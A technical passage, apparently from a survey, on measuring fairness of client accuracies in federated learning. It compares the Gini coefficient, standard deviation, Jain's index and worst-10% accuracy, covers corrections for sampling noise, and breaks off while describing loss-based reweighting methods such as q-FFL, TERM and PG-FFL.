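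## Reading the Gini coefficient beside other measures

The Gini coefficient can fall while clients' accuracies move further apart, as Liu's relation between the coefficient and the average difference implies. This happens in an example from the paper that introduced FedGini, which gives accuracies for ten clients in three rounds of training. The paper's variances do not match these accuracies, so the table below uses recalculated variances. The last column gives the Gini coefficient of the clients' error rates (1 minus accuracy).

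| Round | Mean accuracy (approx.) | Gini of accuracies | Variance | Standard deviation, points | Gini of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% | 0.143 | 0.0206 | 14.4 | 0.194 |
| Second | 65.4% | 0.130 | 0.0219 | 14.8 | 0.246 |
| Third | 74.5% | 0.116 | 0.0228 | 15.1 | 0.339 |

From the first round to the third, inequality among the same ten clients fell by 19% when measured by the Gini coefficient of their accuracies, but rose by 11% when measured by the variance and by 75% when measured by the Gini coefficient of their error rates.

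### Why successes and failures can disagree

If one client has 90% accuracy and another has 70%, their error rates are 10% and 30%. The difference is 20 points either way, so the average difference between clients is the same for accuracies and errors. The Gini coefficient divides that average by twice the mean, and the two means are different. Therefore

$$G_{\text{error}} = G \cdot \frac{\bar a}{1-\bar a}$$

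where $\bar a$ is mean accuracy. The two coefficients are equal at a mean accuracy of 50%. At 80% the one for errors is four times as large, and at 95% it is 19 times as large.

When mean accuracy rises, the Gini coefficient's denominator grows for accuracies and shrinks for errors. In the FedGini example, mean accuracy rose by about 30%, mean error fell by about 40%, and the average difference between clients grew by about 5%. With those changes in the means, the coefficient of accuracies would have fallen and the coefficient of errors would have risen as long as the average difference fell by less than 40% or rose by less than 30%. The Gini coefficient of errors could therefore have risen even if the clients had moved much closer together.

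The reversal also occurs in the FedAvg results published with PG-FFL. The Gini coefficient of accuracies was higher when no two clients shared a class than with IID data, but the Gini coefficient of errors was lower, falling from 0.204 to 0.134 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.126 to 0.070 on CIFAR-100. Judged by errors alone, label skew would appear to make federated learning fairer.

Both versions are valid. If one hospital has 99% accuracy and another has 97%, their patients get correct results almost equally often, but patients at the second get wrong results three times as often. The ratio of errors matters more when each error does serious harm, as in cancer screening. In next-word prediction on a phone, few people would notice the difference. An evaluator who wants to use only one version should choose it before seeing the results, because afterwards they could often pick the one that favours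 their preferred method.

### What health economists did about it

*Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* explains that when a variable has an upper limit, as many measures of health do, researchers can study either attainments, such as the share of people with access to a service, or shortfalls, which are distances from the upper limit. Economists who study income don't face this choice because income has no upper limit. Accuracy is an attainment, and the error rate is the corresponding shortfall.

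Lambert and Zheng (2010), in *On the Consistent Measurement of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, trace the debate over these two kinds of inequality to a 2002 paper by Clarke and colleagues, who argued that attainment and shortfall describe the same thing, so inequality in one should mirror inequality in the other. In data from Australia and Sweden, the two inequalities did not always match.

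The same problem affects the concentration index, a relative of the Gini coefficient that ranks people by social position instead of by health. In an example from *When the technical is also normative*, the index is 0.095 for health and −0.152 for ill-health in the same population. The signs differ because good health is concentrated among the better-off and ill-health among the worse-off. The sizes also differ, and on a health scale from 0 to 1, their ratio implies mean health of about 0.62, by the same formula as for accuracies and errors.

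In *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, Erreygers (2009) derived two indicators that can. One belongs to the Gini family and depends on the average difference between people, without dividing by the mean. The other comes from the coefficient of variation and amounts to using the variance. Lambert and Zheng tested a weaker requirement and found that absolute measures satisfy it but relative measures, which divide by the mean, do not.

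Erreygers also proposed a corrected concentration index. *Barriers in Access to Healthcare Services in Greece Post-COVID-19* gives its formula, which multiplies the ordinary index by four times the mean and divides it by the distance between the variable's bounds. If clients are ordered by their own accuracy, the ordinary index is the Gini coefficient with *n*² in the denominator. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so the corrected value is

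$$E = 4\,\bar a\,G$$

This is twice the average difference over all pairs of clients, including each client paired with itself. It gives the same result for accuracies and errors. In the FedGini example it rises from 0.33 to 0.34 and then 0.35, in agreement with the variance.

*Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality* supports requiring the measures for attainments and shortfalls to rank the same situations in the same order, but considers it too demanding to require the same measure for both. Without that second requirement, an evaluator could use the ordinary Gini coefficient for accuracies and, for errors, divide the average difference by twice (1 minus the mean error). The two would always agree, because 1 minus the mean error is the mean accuracy.

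That restores consistency, but it requires deciding in advance that differences matter relative to successes and not to failures. *Proposing indicators to measure achievement and shortfall inequality consistently* instead constructs indicators that treat achievement and shortfall alike, including some that do not change with the scale of measurement. For client accuracies, the easiest solution is to report an absolute measure, such as the standard deviation, next to the Gini coefficient. Most papers on performance fairness already report the standard deviation or the variance.

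### What the other measures respond to

This comparison of the measures uses three invented federations, the two from the first section and a new one, each with a mean accuracy of 80%. Federation A's five hospitals have accuracies from 78% to 82%. Federation B's have accuracies of 28%, 88%, 93%, 95% and 96%, and Federation C's have 50%, 54%, 98%, 99% and 99%.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B | C |
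|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | *n*² version | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Standard deviation | σ, in points | 1.4 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | σ divided by the mean | 0.018 | 0.327 | 0.286 |
| Jain's index | 1 / (1 + CV²) | 0.9997 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
| Entropy | as a share of its maximum | 0.9999 | 0.958 | 0.973 |
| Atkinson's index | 1 − geometric mean / mean | 0.0002 | 0.086 | 0.046 |
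| Lowest accuracy | in per cent | 78 | 28 | 50 |
| Best-to-worst gap | in points | 4 | 68 | 49 |

B and C have the same Gini coefficient, although B has one hospital with a nearly useless model and C has two with poor models. B is worse on all the other measures, but an evaluator who counted hospitals below 60% accuracy would rate C as worse, because it has two such hospitals to B's one.

The standard deviation squares each client's distance from the mean, so a single client far from the rest has a large effect. It does not show whether that client is above or below the mean. Its maximum also depends on the mean, because accuracies must lie between 0 and 100%. It can reach 50 points when the mean is 50%, but only 22 points when the mean is 5% or 95%.

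The coefficient of variation expresses the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. Like the Gini coefficient, it can therefore give opposite answers for accuracies and errors. Jain's index is usually written as

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_k a_k\right)^2}{n\sum_k a_k^2}$$

but this equals 1 / (1 + CV²) if the standard deviation is calculated with *n* in the denominator. It therefore ranks models exactly as the coefficient of variation does and contains no further information.

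*FairGFL* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists entropy and variance as two common measures of consistency between clients. Entropy is $-\sum_k s_k \ln s_k$, where $s_k$ is client $k$'s accuracy divided by the sum of all clients' accuracies. It is highest, at $\ln n$, when all $n$ shares are equal. That maximum is 1.61 for five clients and 4.61 for a hundred, so raw values from federations of different sizes are not comparable. The maximum minus the entropy is Theil's index, which is roughly CV²/2 when the spread is small.

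Atkinson's index has a parameter ε for aversion to inequality, which the evaluator sets to zero or higher. The table uses ε = 1, where the index compares the geometric mean with the ordinary mean. The geometric mean is 73.1% in federation B, so an evaluator with this degree of aversion would consider B as good as a federation whose hospitals all had 73.1% accuracy. A higher ε gives more weight to the worst-served clients, and B's index is 0.207 at ε = 2. But when ε is 1 or more, a single client with zero accuracy raises the index to its maximum of 1, however well the model serves the others, and such clients are common under strong label skew.

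*Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis* compares inequality indices using criteria that include the principle of transfers, which requires inequality to fall when something passes from a better-off person to a worse-off one. The squared coefficient of variation meets this requirement, because a transfer that leaves the mean unchanged and does not reverse the two people's positions always lowers the variance. The paper, however, lists it as failing for transfers at high levels. The principle matters less for accuracy than for income, since a server can't take correct predictions from one client and give them to another.

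Worst-10% accuracy is the mean accuracy of the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy. It would not change if a method doubled accuracy for the next tenth. The worst tenth can also contain different clients under two methods, so a higher value does not mean that every client with low accuracy has improved. The measure's major advantage is that lowering accuracy for well-served clients cannot improve it.

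The best-to-worst gap is easy to understand, but it depends on just two clients and tends to grow with the number of clients tested. A gap of 30 points among five hospitals therefore suggests more inequality than the same gap among a thousand phones. Making the best-served client's model worse also narrows the gap.

### How Jain's index compresses differences

Most published values of Jain's index are close to 1, even when some clients have very low accuracy. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the index for seven methods in eight settings, and 48 of the 56 values are above 0.97. Seven of the other eight come from the skin-lesion dataset FedISIC.

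The squaring causes this compression. A coefficient of variation of 0.1 gives an index of 0.990, and one of 0.2 gives 0.962, so doubling the spread lowers the index by less than 0.03. At a mean accuracy of 80%, a standard deviation of 14 points still gives an index of 0.97. Because accuracy lies between 0 and 100%, Jain's index also cannot fall below the mean accuracy, which is 0.80 in this example. It reaches that minimum when every client has an accuracy of either 100% or zero.

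The paper's results on Kvasir, a set of endoscopic images in eight classes, show what the Gini coefficient can hide. The experiment split the images among five clients at α = 0.5. FedProx is a version of FedAvg that keeps the clients' copies of the model close to the global model. IFCA trains one model for each group of clients. FedFew, the method the paper proposes, lets each client choose among three shared models. Accuracies are in per cent.

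| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.0 | 2.3 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 0.999 |
| FedFew | 92.8 | 6.1 | 83.9 | 99.8 | 0.996 |
| FedProx | 79.9 | 11.2 | 57.5 | 86.6 | 0.981 |
| IFCA | 82.1 | 21.9 | 40.2 | 100.0 | 0.934 |

The standard deviation is almost five times as large for FedProx as for FedAvg, but Jain's index is only 0.018 lower. With IFCA, one client has 40% accuracy and another has 100%, yet the index is 0.934.

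A high Jain's index can also lead researchers to describe a method generously. Behfar and Mortier report an average accuracy of 80.4% and a Jain's index of 0.975 for their method, and call its accuracy fairness near-perfect. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 13 points across their 100 clients. Their method still did far better than q-FFL, whose index of 0.72 and average accuracy of 60.1% imply a standard deviation of about 37 points.

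A reader can recover the standard deviation from Jain's index *J* by calculating the coefficient of variation, CV = √(1/*J* − 1), and multiplying it by the mean accuracy. This requires an index reported to at least three decimal places. If a paper reports 0.99, the true value could be anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995, so at a mean accuracy of 80% the standard deviation could be from 5.7 to 9.9 percentage points.

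### Levelling down

In the Kvasir table, FedAvg has the best Jain's index and the smallest standard deviation. But FedFew's lowest client accuracy is 1.7 points higher than FedAvg's, and its highest is 10.6 points higher. FedAvg scores better on these measures of spread because its best-served clients do less well than FedFew's.

Any measure of spread, used alone, can favour levelling down, which makes results more equal by making well-served clients worse off without helping the others. In the FedPCD benchmark, Irshaid and colleagues compared their method with ten others on CIFAR-100, using three levels of label skew and two rates of client participation. AFL, which gives more weight to clients with high loss, had the smallest standard deviation in all six settings. However, its mean accuracy was only 5.64% to 14.55%, while the best method in each setting reached 18.33% to 36.47%.

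The table shows the setting with α = 0.1 and five of 100 clients training per round. For FedPCD, it uses the variant with the highest mean accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Method | Mean, % | Standard deviation, points | Worst tenth, % | CV of accuracies | CV of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 10.5 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.058 |
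| FedAvg | 14.4 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| FedPCD | 28.2 | 7.4 | 16.7 | 0.26 | 0.103 |

AFL looks fairest by the standard deviation and the relative spread of errors, but least fair by the relative spread of accuracies. Its worst-served clients also have lower accuracy than those of any other method. In all six CIFAR-100 settings, the worst tenth of clients had lower accuracy with AFL than with FedAvg, so AFL's lower standard deviation did not help the clients it is meant to protect.

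The most likely reason is that AFL's model had learned little by the end of training. When most clients' accuracies are close to zero, they are also close to each other. AFL did better on Fashion-MNIST, at α = 0.01 and with ten clients per round, where it lowered the standard deviation from FedAvg's 19.6 points to 13.7 and raised the accuracy of the worst tenth of clients from 30.5% to 44.7%.

The AFL results also show a weakness in the remedy from health economics, which is to use an absolute measure. Such a measure gives the same result for accuracies and errors, but it also gives a good score to a model that performs almost equally badly for every client. Irshaid and colleagues similarly consider the standard deviation meaningful only beside a competitive mean. They add Jain's index because it does not grow with the level of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, AFL ranks last on this index in four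 of the six settings and next to last in the other two.

Jain's index does not reliably detect levelling down either. On CIFAR-10, at α = 0.01 and with ten clients per round, it was 0.935 for AFL and 0.926 for FedAvg, so AFL appeared slightly fairer. But AFL's mean accuracy was 43.9% against FedAvg's 57.5%, and the worst tenth of its clients averaged 22.2% against 29.9%. Like the Gini coefficient, the index stays the same if every client loses the same fraction of its accuracy, while the mean and the worst-tenth accuracy both fall.

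### The figures to report

Four numbers give readers most of what they need, if the paper also reports them for FedAvg on the same clients and test data.

| Figure | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| Mean client accuracy, with all clients weighted equally | Reveals a general loss of accuracy and allows conversion between measures |
| Worst-10% accuracy | Shows how well the model works for badly served clients, and levelling down cannot improve it |
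| Standard deviation of client accuracies, in points | Measures the spread on a scale that is the same for accuracies and errors |
| Gini coefficient of client accuracies, with its denominator and the number of clients | Allows comparison with other papers and depends less on a single extreme client than the standard deviation |

With fewer than about 20 clients, the worst tenth is fewer than two clients, so the lowest accuracy should replace the figure for that tenth. The Gini coefficient is the easiest of the four measures to leave out, but it is worth including when earlier work on the same task used it. Readers can multiply it by $\bar a/(1-\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the mean accuracy, to get the Gini coefficient of the errors. Jain's index and the coefficient of variation don't need their own columns because readers can calculate both from the mean and standard deviation.

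If the Gini coefficient falls but the standard deviation rises, as in the FedGini example, mean accuracy has improved but the differences between clients in percentage points have not narrowed. If both measures of spread fall but the worst-10% accuracy does not rise, the method has either lowered the accuracy of the better clients or helped only clients outside the worst tenth. The mean will usually fall in the first case and rise in the second. The best evidence that a method has narrowed the gap is a smaller standard deviation and a higher worst-10% accuracy, with a mean at least about as high as FedAvg's.

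## Separating real inequality from sampling noise

Two clients will usually measure different accuracies even when the model's true accuracy is the same for both, because each has a limited number of test examples. If the true accuracy is 80%, the model may classify 84 of 100 test examples correctly at one client and 77 of 100 at the other. Every measure of spread includes this sampling noise, so the Gini coefficient will be above zero even when the true accuracies are equal.

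### How much inequality chance produces

A client's true accuracy *p* is the share of predictions that would be right over an unlimited supply of its data. With *m* independent test examples, its measured accuracy has variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

If all clients have the same *p* and *m*, and their measured accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the average difference between two clients is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Dividing by twice the mean gives the Gini coefficient to expect from noise alone, in its *n*(*n* − 1) version:

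$$G_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{p\sqrt{\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{\pi\,p\,m}}$$

| True accuracy of every client | 20 test examples | 100 test examples | 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| 80% | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 95% | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many test examples. Noise also adds more to the Gini coefficient of a less accurate model, so a method with low mean accuracy looks less equal even if it treats its clients alike.

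The paper that introduced FedGini includes a useful check on sampling noise, a CIFAR-10 experiment in which 100 clients had IID data. Under one shared model, these clients should all have had the same true accuracy. FedAvg's mean accuracy was 66.75%, with a variance across clients of 23 (in squared percentage points) and a Gini coefficient of 0.040.

The FedGini paper bases its data split on *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which divides CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and keeps 20% of each client's images for testing. Each client has 100 test images if the split covers only the 50,000 training images, or 120 if it covers all 60,000. Dividing the official 10,000 test images evenly would also give each client 100.

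If each client has 100 images, noise alone should produce a variance of 22 and a Gini coefficient of 0.040, almost exactly the published values. With 120 images per client, it should produce 18.5 and 0.036. A variance estimated from 100 clients is uncertain by about plus or minus 25%, so the published variance of 23 is consistent with noise alone in both cases.

At α = 0.5, the FedGini paper reports a Gini coefficient of 0.039, slightly lower than with IID data. With a similar mean accuracy and 100 test images per client, a model that is equally accurate for every client would produce a coefficient between about 0.034 and 0.046 in 95% of tests. The reported coefficient is within this range, so it shows no measurable unfairness, and a score of 0.036 from a competing method would not show that the method is fairer.

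The Gini coefficient is also suspiciously low for label skew. By the formula derived earlier, if class recalls had a standard deviation of 0.15, client accuracies would have a standard deviation of 6.1 points at α = 0.5. Adding sampling noise would bring the coefficient to about 0.065. Either the recalls were much closer together than that, or the clients' test images did not follow their own class mixes.

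### Larger and pooled test sets

The simplest remedy is more test data. *A Practical Recipe for Federated Learning Under Statistical Heterogeneity Experimental Design* (2023) shows that the reported accuracy of the same clients changes with the share of their local test data used for evaluation, and recommends using all of it at every client. Testing only some clients adds another source of error. *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022) describes how, when clients are dissimilar, testing only a sample of them can lead to the worse of two configurations being ranked first.

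For a shared model under label skew, clients can also pool their test results without sharing their data. Each client reports how many test examples it has in each class and how many the model got right. The server adds up these counts to get the recall on each class, then calculates each client's accuracy by weighting the recalls by that client's class proportions. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so for a client with a single class and a recall of 70%, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The standard error would be 4.6 points if the client used only 100 test images of its own.

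Like the identity it relies on, this method suits simulated splits better than hospitals. It also reveals each client's class counts to the server.

A large common test set does not reduce the randomness that comes from training. Naseer and Shoaib had 1,900 test articles on each AG News topic, so DistilBERT's lowest client accuracy, 30.7%, has a standard error of about one percentage point at most. The more serious source of doubt is that they used only one seed.

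### Subtracting the expected noise

When test sets can't grow, the evaluator can estimate how much of the spread is noise and remove it. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked this out for differences in model performance between demographic groups, and their reasoning carries over to clients. On average, the variance of the measured accuracies equals the variance of the true accuracies plus the average noise variance. Their corrected estimator follows directly:

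1. Measure each client's accuracy $a_k$ on its $m_k$ test examples.
2. Calculate the variance of these accuracies over the $K$ clients, with $K-1$ in the denominator.
3. Estimate each client's noise variance as $a_k(1-a_k)/m_k$, and average these estimates over the clients.
4. Subtract that average from the variance in step 2. If the result is negative, set it to zero.

William Cochran introduced this method in 1954, and statisticians use it to judge how much the results of separate medical studies really differ. With very small test sets, $m_k - 1$ is a better denominator in step 3, because $a_k(1-a_k)/m_k$ is slightly too low on average. An evaluator who averages over several runs should do so before setting negative values to zero, because otherwise the average is too high.

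Other measures share this problem with the variance. In a simulation, Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and tested six measures, including the best-to-worst gap. All six overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew as the groups got smaller. For the same reason, measured inequality will be higher when an experimenter splits a fixed amount of test data over 100 clients than over ten.

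Correcting two results from Irshaid and colleagues for sampling noise shows how much the noise can matter. Both results are for CIFAR-10 at α = 1, with ten of 100 clients training per round. The correction assumes 100 test images per client and estimates every client's noise from the mean accuracy.

| | FedAvg | FedPCD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 72.94% | 77.51% |
| Measured standard deviation, points | 5.65 | 4.68 |
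| Measured variance | 31.9 | 21.9 |
| Expected noise variance | 19.7 | 17.4 |
| Corrected variance | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| Corrected standard deviation, points | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Gini coefficient before correction (approx.) | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| Gini coefficient after correction (approx.) | 0.027 | 0.015 |

For FedAvg, the noise variance is 0.7294 × 0.2706 / 100 = 0.00197, or 19.7 squared percentage points, which is more than 60% of the measured variance. FedPCD lowers the standard deviation by 17% before the correction and by 39% after it, so in this case the uncorrected figure understates the improvement.

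The corrected improvement depends heavily on the number of test images per client. With 120 images, it would be 31%. With 80, noise would account for practically all of FedPCD's variance. If a paper reports a spread without the number of test examples per client, readers can't tell these cases apart.

Each Gini coefficient in the table is the corresponding standard deviation divided by the mean and by √π. The squares of the real and noise coefficients add up to the square of the measured one (0.044² ≈ 0.034² + 0.027²), so subtracting the noise coefficient directly from the measured one would remove too much.

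### Bootstrap intervals

A corrected value is still an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval, which is usually calculated with the bootstrap. This method draws a new test set of the same size from each client's test examples, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

For measures of spread, the plain version fails badly. The original test set was already a random sample, and resampling it adds a second helping of noise of about the same size, so the resampled accuracies are more spread out than the measured ones. Subtracting the noise once is no longer enough. Lum and colleagues derive the noise variance to subtract in each resample, where $a_k^*$ is the resampled accuracy:

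$$\frac{2a_k^*(1-a_k^*)}{m_k} - \frac{a_k^*(1-a_k^*)}{m_k^2}$$

This "double-corrected" estimator was tested on 100 simulated groups, with 1,000 repetitions. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

| True accuracies | Examples per group | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | 10 to 90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
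| 10% to 90% | 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups had the same true accuracy, the ordinary intervals never included zero, so an evaluator would have found a significant disparity every time. Lum and colleagues found a similar problem on real data. They trained a classifier on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then compared how often it recognised high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected intervals ruled out equal recognition rates across groups, while the double-corrected ones did not.

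Statisticians have developed confidence intervals for the Gini coefficient, mostly for incomes. *Semiparametric inference on Gini indices of two semicontinuous populations* (2021) compares eight kinds and finds that calibrating with the bootstrap improves their coverage. *Jackknife Empirical Likelihood-based inference for S-Gini indices* (2017) uses a method that leaves out one observation at a time and gets shorter intervals than the bootstrap in small samples. These intervals treat each value as exact and account only for the uncertainty from sampling part of the population. They suit a sample of phones with large test sets, but they don't remove the noise in each phone's measured accuracy.

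The bootstrap is also unreliable for a single client with few test examples. If the model gets all 20 of a client's test examples right, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) cites a proof that the worst-case coverage of any bootstrap interval for a proportion is zero, whatever the sample size. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives 84% to 100% for the same client.

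### Repeated seeds and repeated partitions

Training is also random, because the seed determines the starting parameters and which clients take part in each round. *FedGPS* (2025) used three training seeds in each of five skewed settings at α = 0.1, and in some settings accuracy varied by ±2 points or more.

A new partition can change the result far more than a new seed. In language-model experiments, *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) reports a standard deviation in final loss across seeds of 0.0005 to 0.0016 with IID data and 0.018 to 0.025 at α = 0.5. The mean loss hardly changed, and the paper attributes the extra variation to the draw of the partition. Running five seeds on one partition therefore gives little information about what would happen to clients with other class mixes.

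Averaging the Gini coefficient over five runs does not remove the upward bias from small test sets, because each run's coefficient contains that bias.

*MedFL-Stress* (2026) ran each of its brain tumour outlining experiments with five random seeds. The hospitals' scans differed in appearance, so this was not label skew. It used the Dice score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one. q-FedAvg, which favours clients with high loss, had the highest average score of the four methods at the worst-served hospital (0.508), but its lead over FedAvg could easily be due to chance (p = 0.436).

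The only significant result was that FedProx did worse than FedAvg at the worst-served hospital (p = 0.019), and even that p-value rises to about 0.057 after correcting for three comparisons with FedAvg. The paper also stresses that the gap between the best and worst hospitals was above zero in every run. This is weak evidence of real inequality, because the gap can't be negative and so noise alone would keep it above zero. The evidence would be stronger if the same hospital came last in every run.

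### Comparing methods on the same clients

Much of the variation between runs affects all methods alike, since a hard partition is hard for each of them. Giving every method the same partition and seed, then analysing the differences between their results, removes that shared variation. Irshaid and colleagues used the same data split, starting parameters, sequence of participating clients, batch order and test sets for every method within each of five seeds.

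Pairing runs by seed can reveal a difference that an unpaired comparison would miss. In *ORDERS* (2026), a study of personalised methods, ORDERS beat its own "uniform" variant on CIFAR-10 by 0.17, 0.30, 0.48, 0.17 and 0.11 accuracy points over five seeds, or 0.25 on average. The standard error of that average is 0.07 when the runs are paired but 0.48 when they are treated as unrelated, so only the paired analysis detects the difference. After both received the same fine-tuning, the average lead was 0.35 points with a paired standard error of 0.22, which is not significant. All five seeds used the same partition, so neither result extends to other splits.

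Software can also affect differences this small. According to *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026), effects below one percentage point are smaller than several artefacts of the test setup. For instance, adding up client updates in the order they arrive changes the rounding and so the trained model.

The same paper shows why a non-significant difference does not prove equality. When clients held disjoint classes, its alternative way of combining updates was 0.23 points less accurate than the weighted mean over 15 paired seeds (p = 0.36). The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.66 to +0.20, extending past the half-point margin set for calling the two equivalent, so the experiment could establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

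To compare two methods' Gini coefficients, the evaluator can take their difference on each partition and average the differences over partitions. With only one partition, a bootstrap over clients should keep each client's accuracies under the two methods together. *Nonparametric methods for comparing distribution functionals for dependent samples* (2025) develops intervals for this kind of paired difference and describes the usual formula for independent samples as incorrect in this case.

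Pairing doesn't cancel the bias from noise if the methods differ in mean accuracy. In the FedPCD example, noise alone would give FedAvg a Gini coefficient of 0.034 and FedPCD one of 0.030.

### Small clients in the worst tenth

Worst-10% accuracy is too low on average, because the clients with the lowest measured accuracy include some that were just unlucky with their test examples. In a normal distribution, the lowest tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. For FedAvg in the example above, that gives 63.0%, close to the published 63.3%. The corrected standard deviation gives 66.8%, so about 3.5 points of the apparent shortfall would be noise.

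Unequal client sizes make this worse. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% at each of 100 clients, where 80 clients have 200 test examples each and the other 20 have ten each. The small clients hold about 1% of the test data, but on average they make up six or seven of the ten clients with the lowest measured accuracy, and the measured worst-10% accuracy is about 68%.

Strong label skew often produces clients with too little test data to show whether their low accuracy is real or due to chance. The model may really serve these clients badly. Leaving them out is a poor solution because, as Lum and colleagues warn, dropping small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

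*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that evaluators who ignore uncertainty flag random fluctuations as bias and overlook small but real disparities in large groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the "significant excess", the part of a group's disparity that noise can't plausibly explain. Applied to clients, this method would count a shortfall with an interval of 3 to 12 points as 3, and one with an interval of −2 to 20 as zero. This prevents false alarms, but a client with ten test examples could have a true shortfall of 15 points and add nothing to the total.

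Splitting each client's test set in half gives more information about the worst tenth of clients. The evaluator picks the worst tenth on one half and measures their accuracy on the other. The result is too high on average, because some of the chosen clients are not truly among the worst. The ordinary figure is too low, so the two figures bracket the true value. For the smallest clients, half a test set may be too small, and recalls pooled over all clients are then the best available estimate.

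## Giving badly served clients more weight

FedAvg weights each client only by how much data it has. Many fairness methods instead base the weight on how well the current model serves the client, so that clients with high loss or low accuracy have more influence on the next update. These weights have to change during training, because nobody knows beforehand which clients will do badly. Naseer and Shoaib tried favouring small clients, but this did not help the worst-served client.

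Under pure label skew, reweighting clients changes the objective only by reweighting classes. If $\ell_c$ is the model's average loss on class *c*, $\pi_{kc}$ is client *k*'s share of that class and $u_k$ is the client's weight, then

$$\sum_k u_k F_k(w) = \sum_c \Big(\sum_k u_k \pi_{kc}\Big)\,\ell_c(w)$$

To help a client whose images are mostly ships, the server has to give ship images more weight in training. Other clients with many ships benefit too, while clients with few ships may lose accuracy.

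### Weights based on the loss

AFL (agnostic federated learning), from 2019, trains the model for the worst possible mixture of clients:

$$\min_w \max_{u} \sum_k u_k F_k(w), \qquad u_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k u_k = 1$$

The sum is largest when all the weight is on the client with the highest loss, so lowering any other client's loss does not improve the objective. Li and colleagues consider this too rigid, and point out that AFL's original tests had only two or three clients. In the FedPCD benchmark, AFL's accuracy was very low with 100 clients on CIFAR-100.

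Their own method, q-FFL, raises each client's loss to a power:

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

The gradient of this objective is $\sum_k p_k F_k^q \nabla F_k$, so each client's usual weight $p_k$ is multiplied by its loss to the power *q*. The objective is the same as FedAvg's when *q* = 0 and approaches AFL's when *q* is very large.

TERM (tilted empirical risk minimisation), a later method from the same researchers, uses an exponential instead of a power:

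$$\min_w \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_k p_k\, e^{tF_k(w)}$$

In TERM, a client's weight is proportional to $p_k e^{tF_k}$. TERM's objective also approaches FedAvg's as *t* approaches zero, and AFL's as *t* becomes very large. The table shows how the total weight is divided among four hypothetical clients of equal size.

| Loss | FedAvg | q-FFL, *q* = 1 | q-FFL, *q* = 2 | TERM, *t* = 1 | TERM, *t* = 2 | AFL |
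|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 8% | 2% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 17% | 8% | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 18% | 22% | 15% | 0% |
| 1.50 | 25% | 50% | 72% | 47% | 69% | 100% |

q-FFL responds to the ratios between losses and TERM to the differences. If all four losses fell to a tenth of these values, q-FFL's shares would stay the same, while TERM's at *t* = 1 would range only from 24% to 27%. TERM therefore has less and less effect as training lowers the losses, unless *t* rises.

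A client can't train on $F_k^{q+1}$ with ordinary small batches, because the power applies to its average loss and not to each example. Li and colleagues get around this with an algorithm called q-FedAvg:

1. The server picks clients at random, with probabilities proportional to their amounts of data, and sends them the model.
2. Each client measures its loss $F_k$ on that model, then trains as in FedAvg. Let $d_k$ be the old parameters minus the newly trained ones.
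3. The server combines the changes into a new model:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \frac{\sum_k F_k^q\, d_k}{\sum_k F_k^q + qL\sum_k F_k^{q-1}\lVert d_k\rVert^2}$$

The constant *L* is the inverse of a step size tuned for *q* = 0. Without the second term in the denominator, the update would be an average of the clients' changes, weighted by $F_k^q$. The second term shortens the step when *q* is above zero, because a higher power makes the objective steeper. This way, the experimenter doesn't have to tune the step size again for every *q*. But the shorter step could also leave a model with a high *q* undertrained after a fixed number of rounds, and its lower accuracy would look like a result of giving badly served clients more weight.

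In the original 2019 experiments, q-FFL lowered the variance of client accuracies by 45% on average while keeping mean accuracy about the same. It has since become a standard baseline.

### PG-FFL and its reward

PG-FFL, from 2022, uses reinforcement learning to choose the weights. A small neural network, the policy, takes the parameters of the clients' trained models as input and outputs one number per client. The method draws each client's weight from a normal distribution centred on that number, and the server averages the models with these weights. The clients then report accuracy on small validation sets, and the policy receives the reward

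$$r = -\bar a \log G$$

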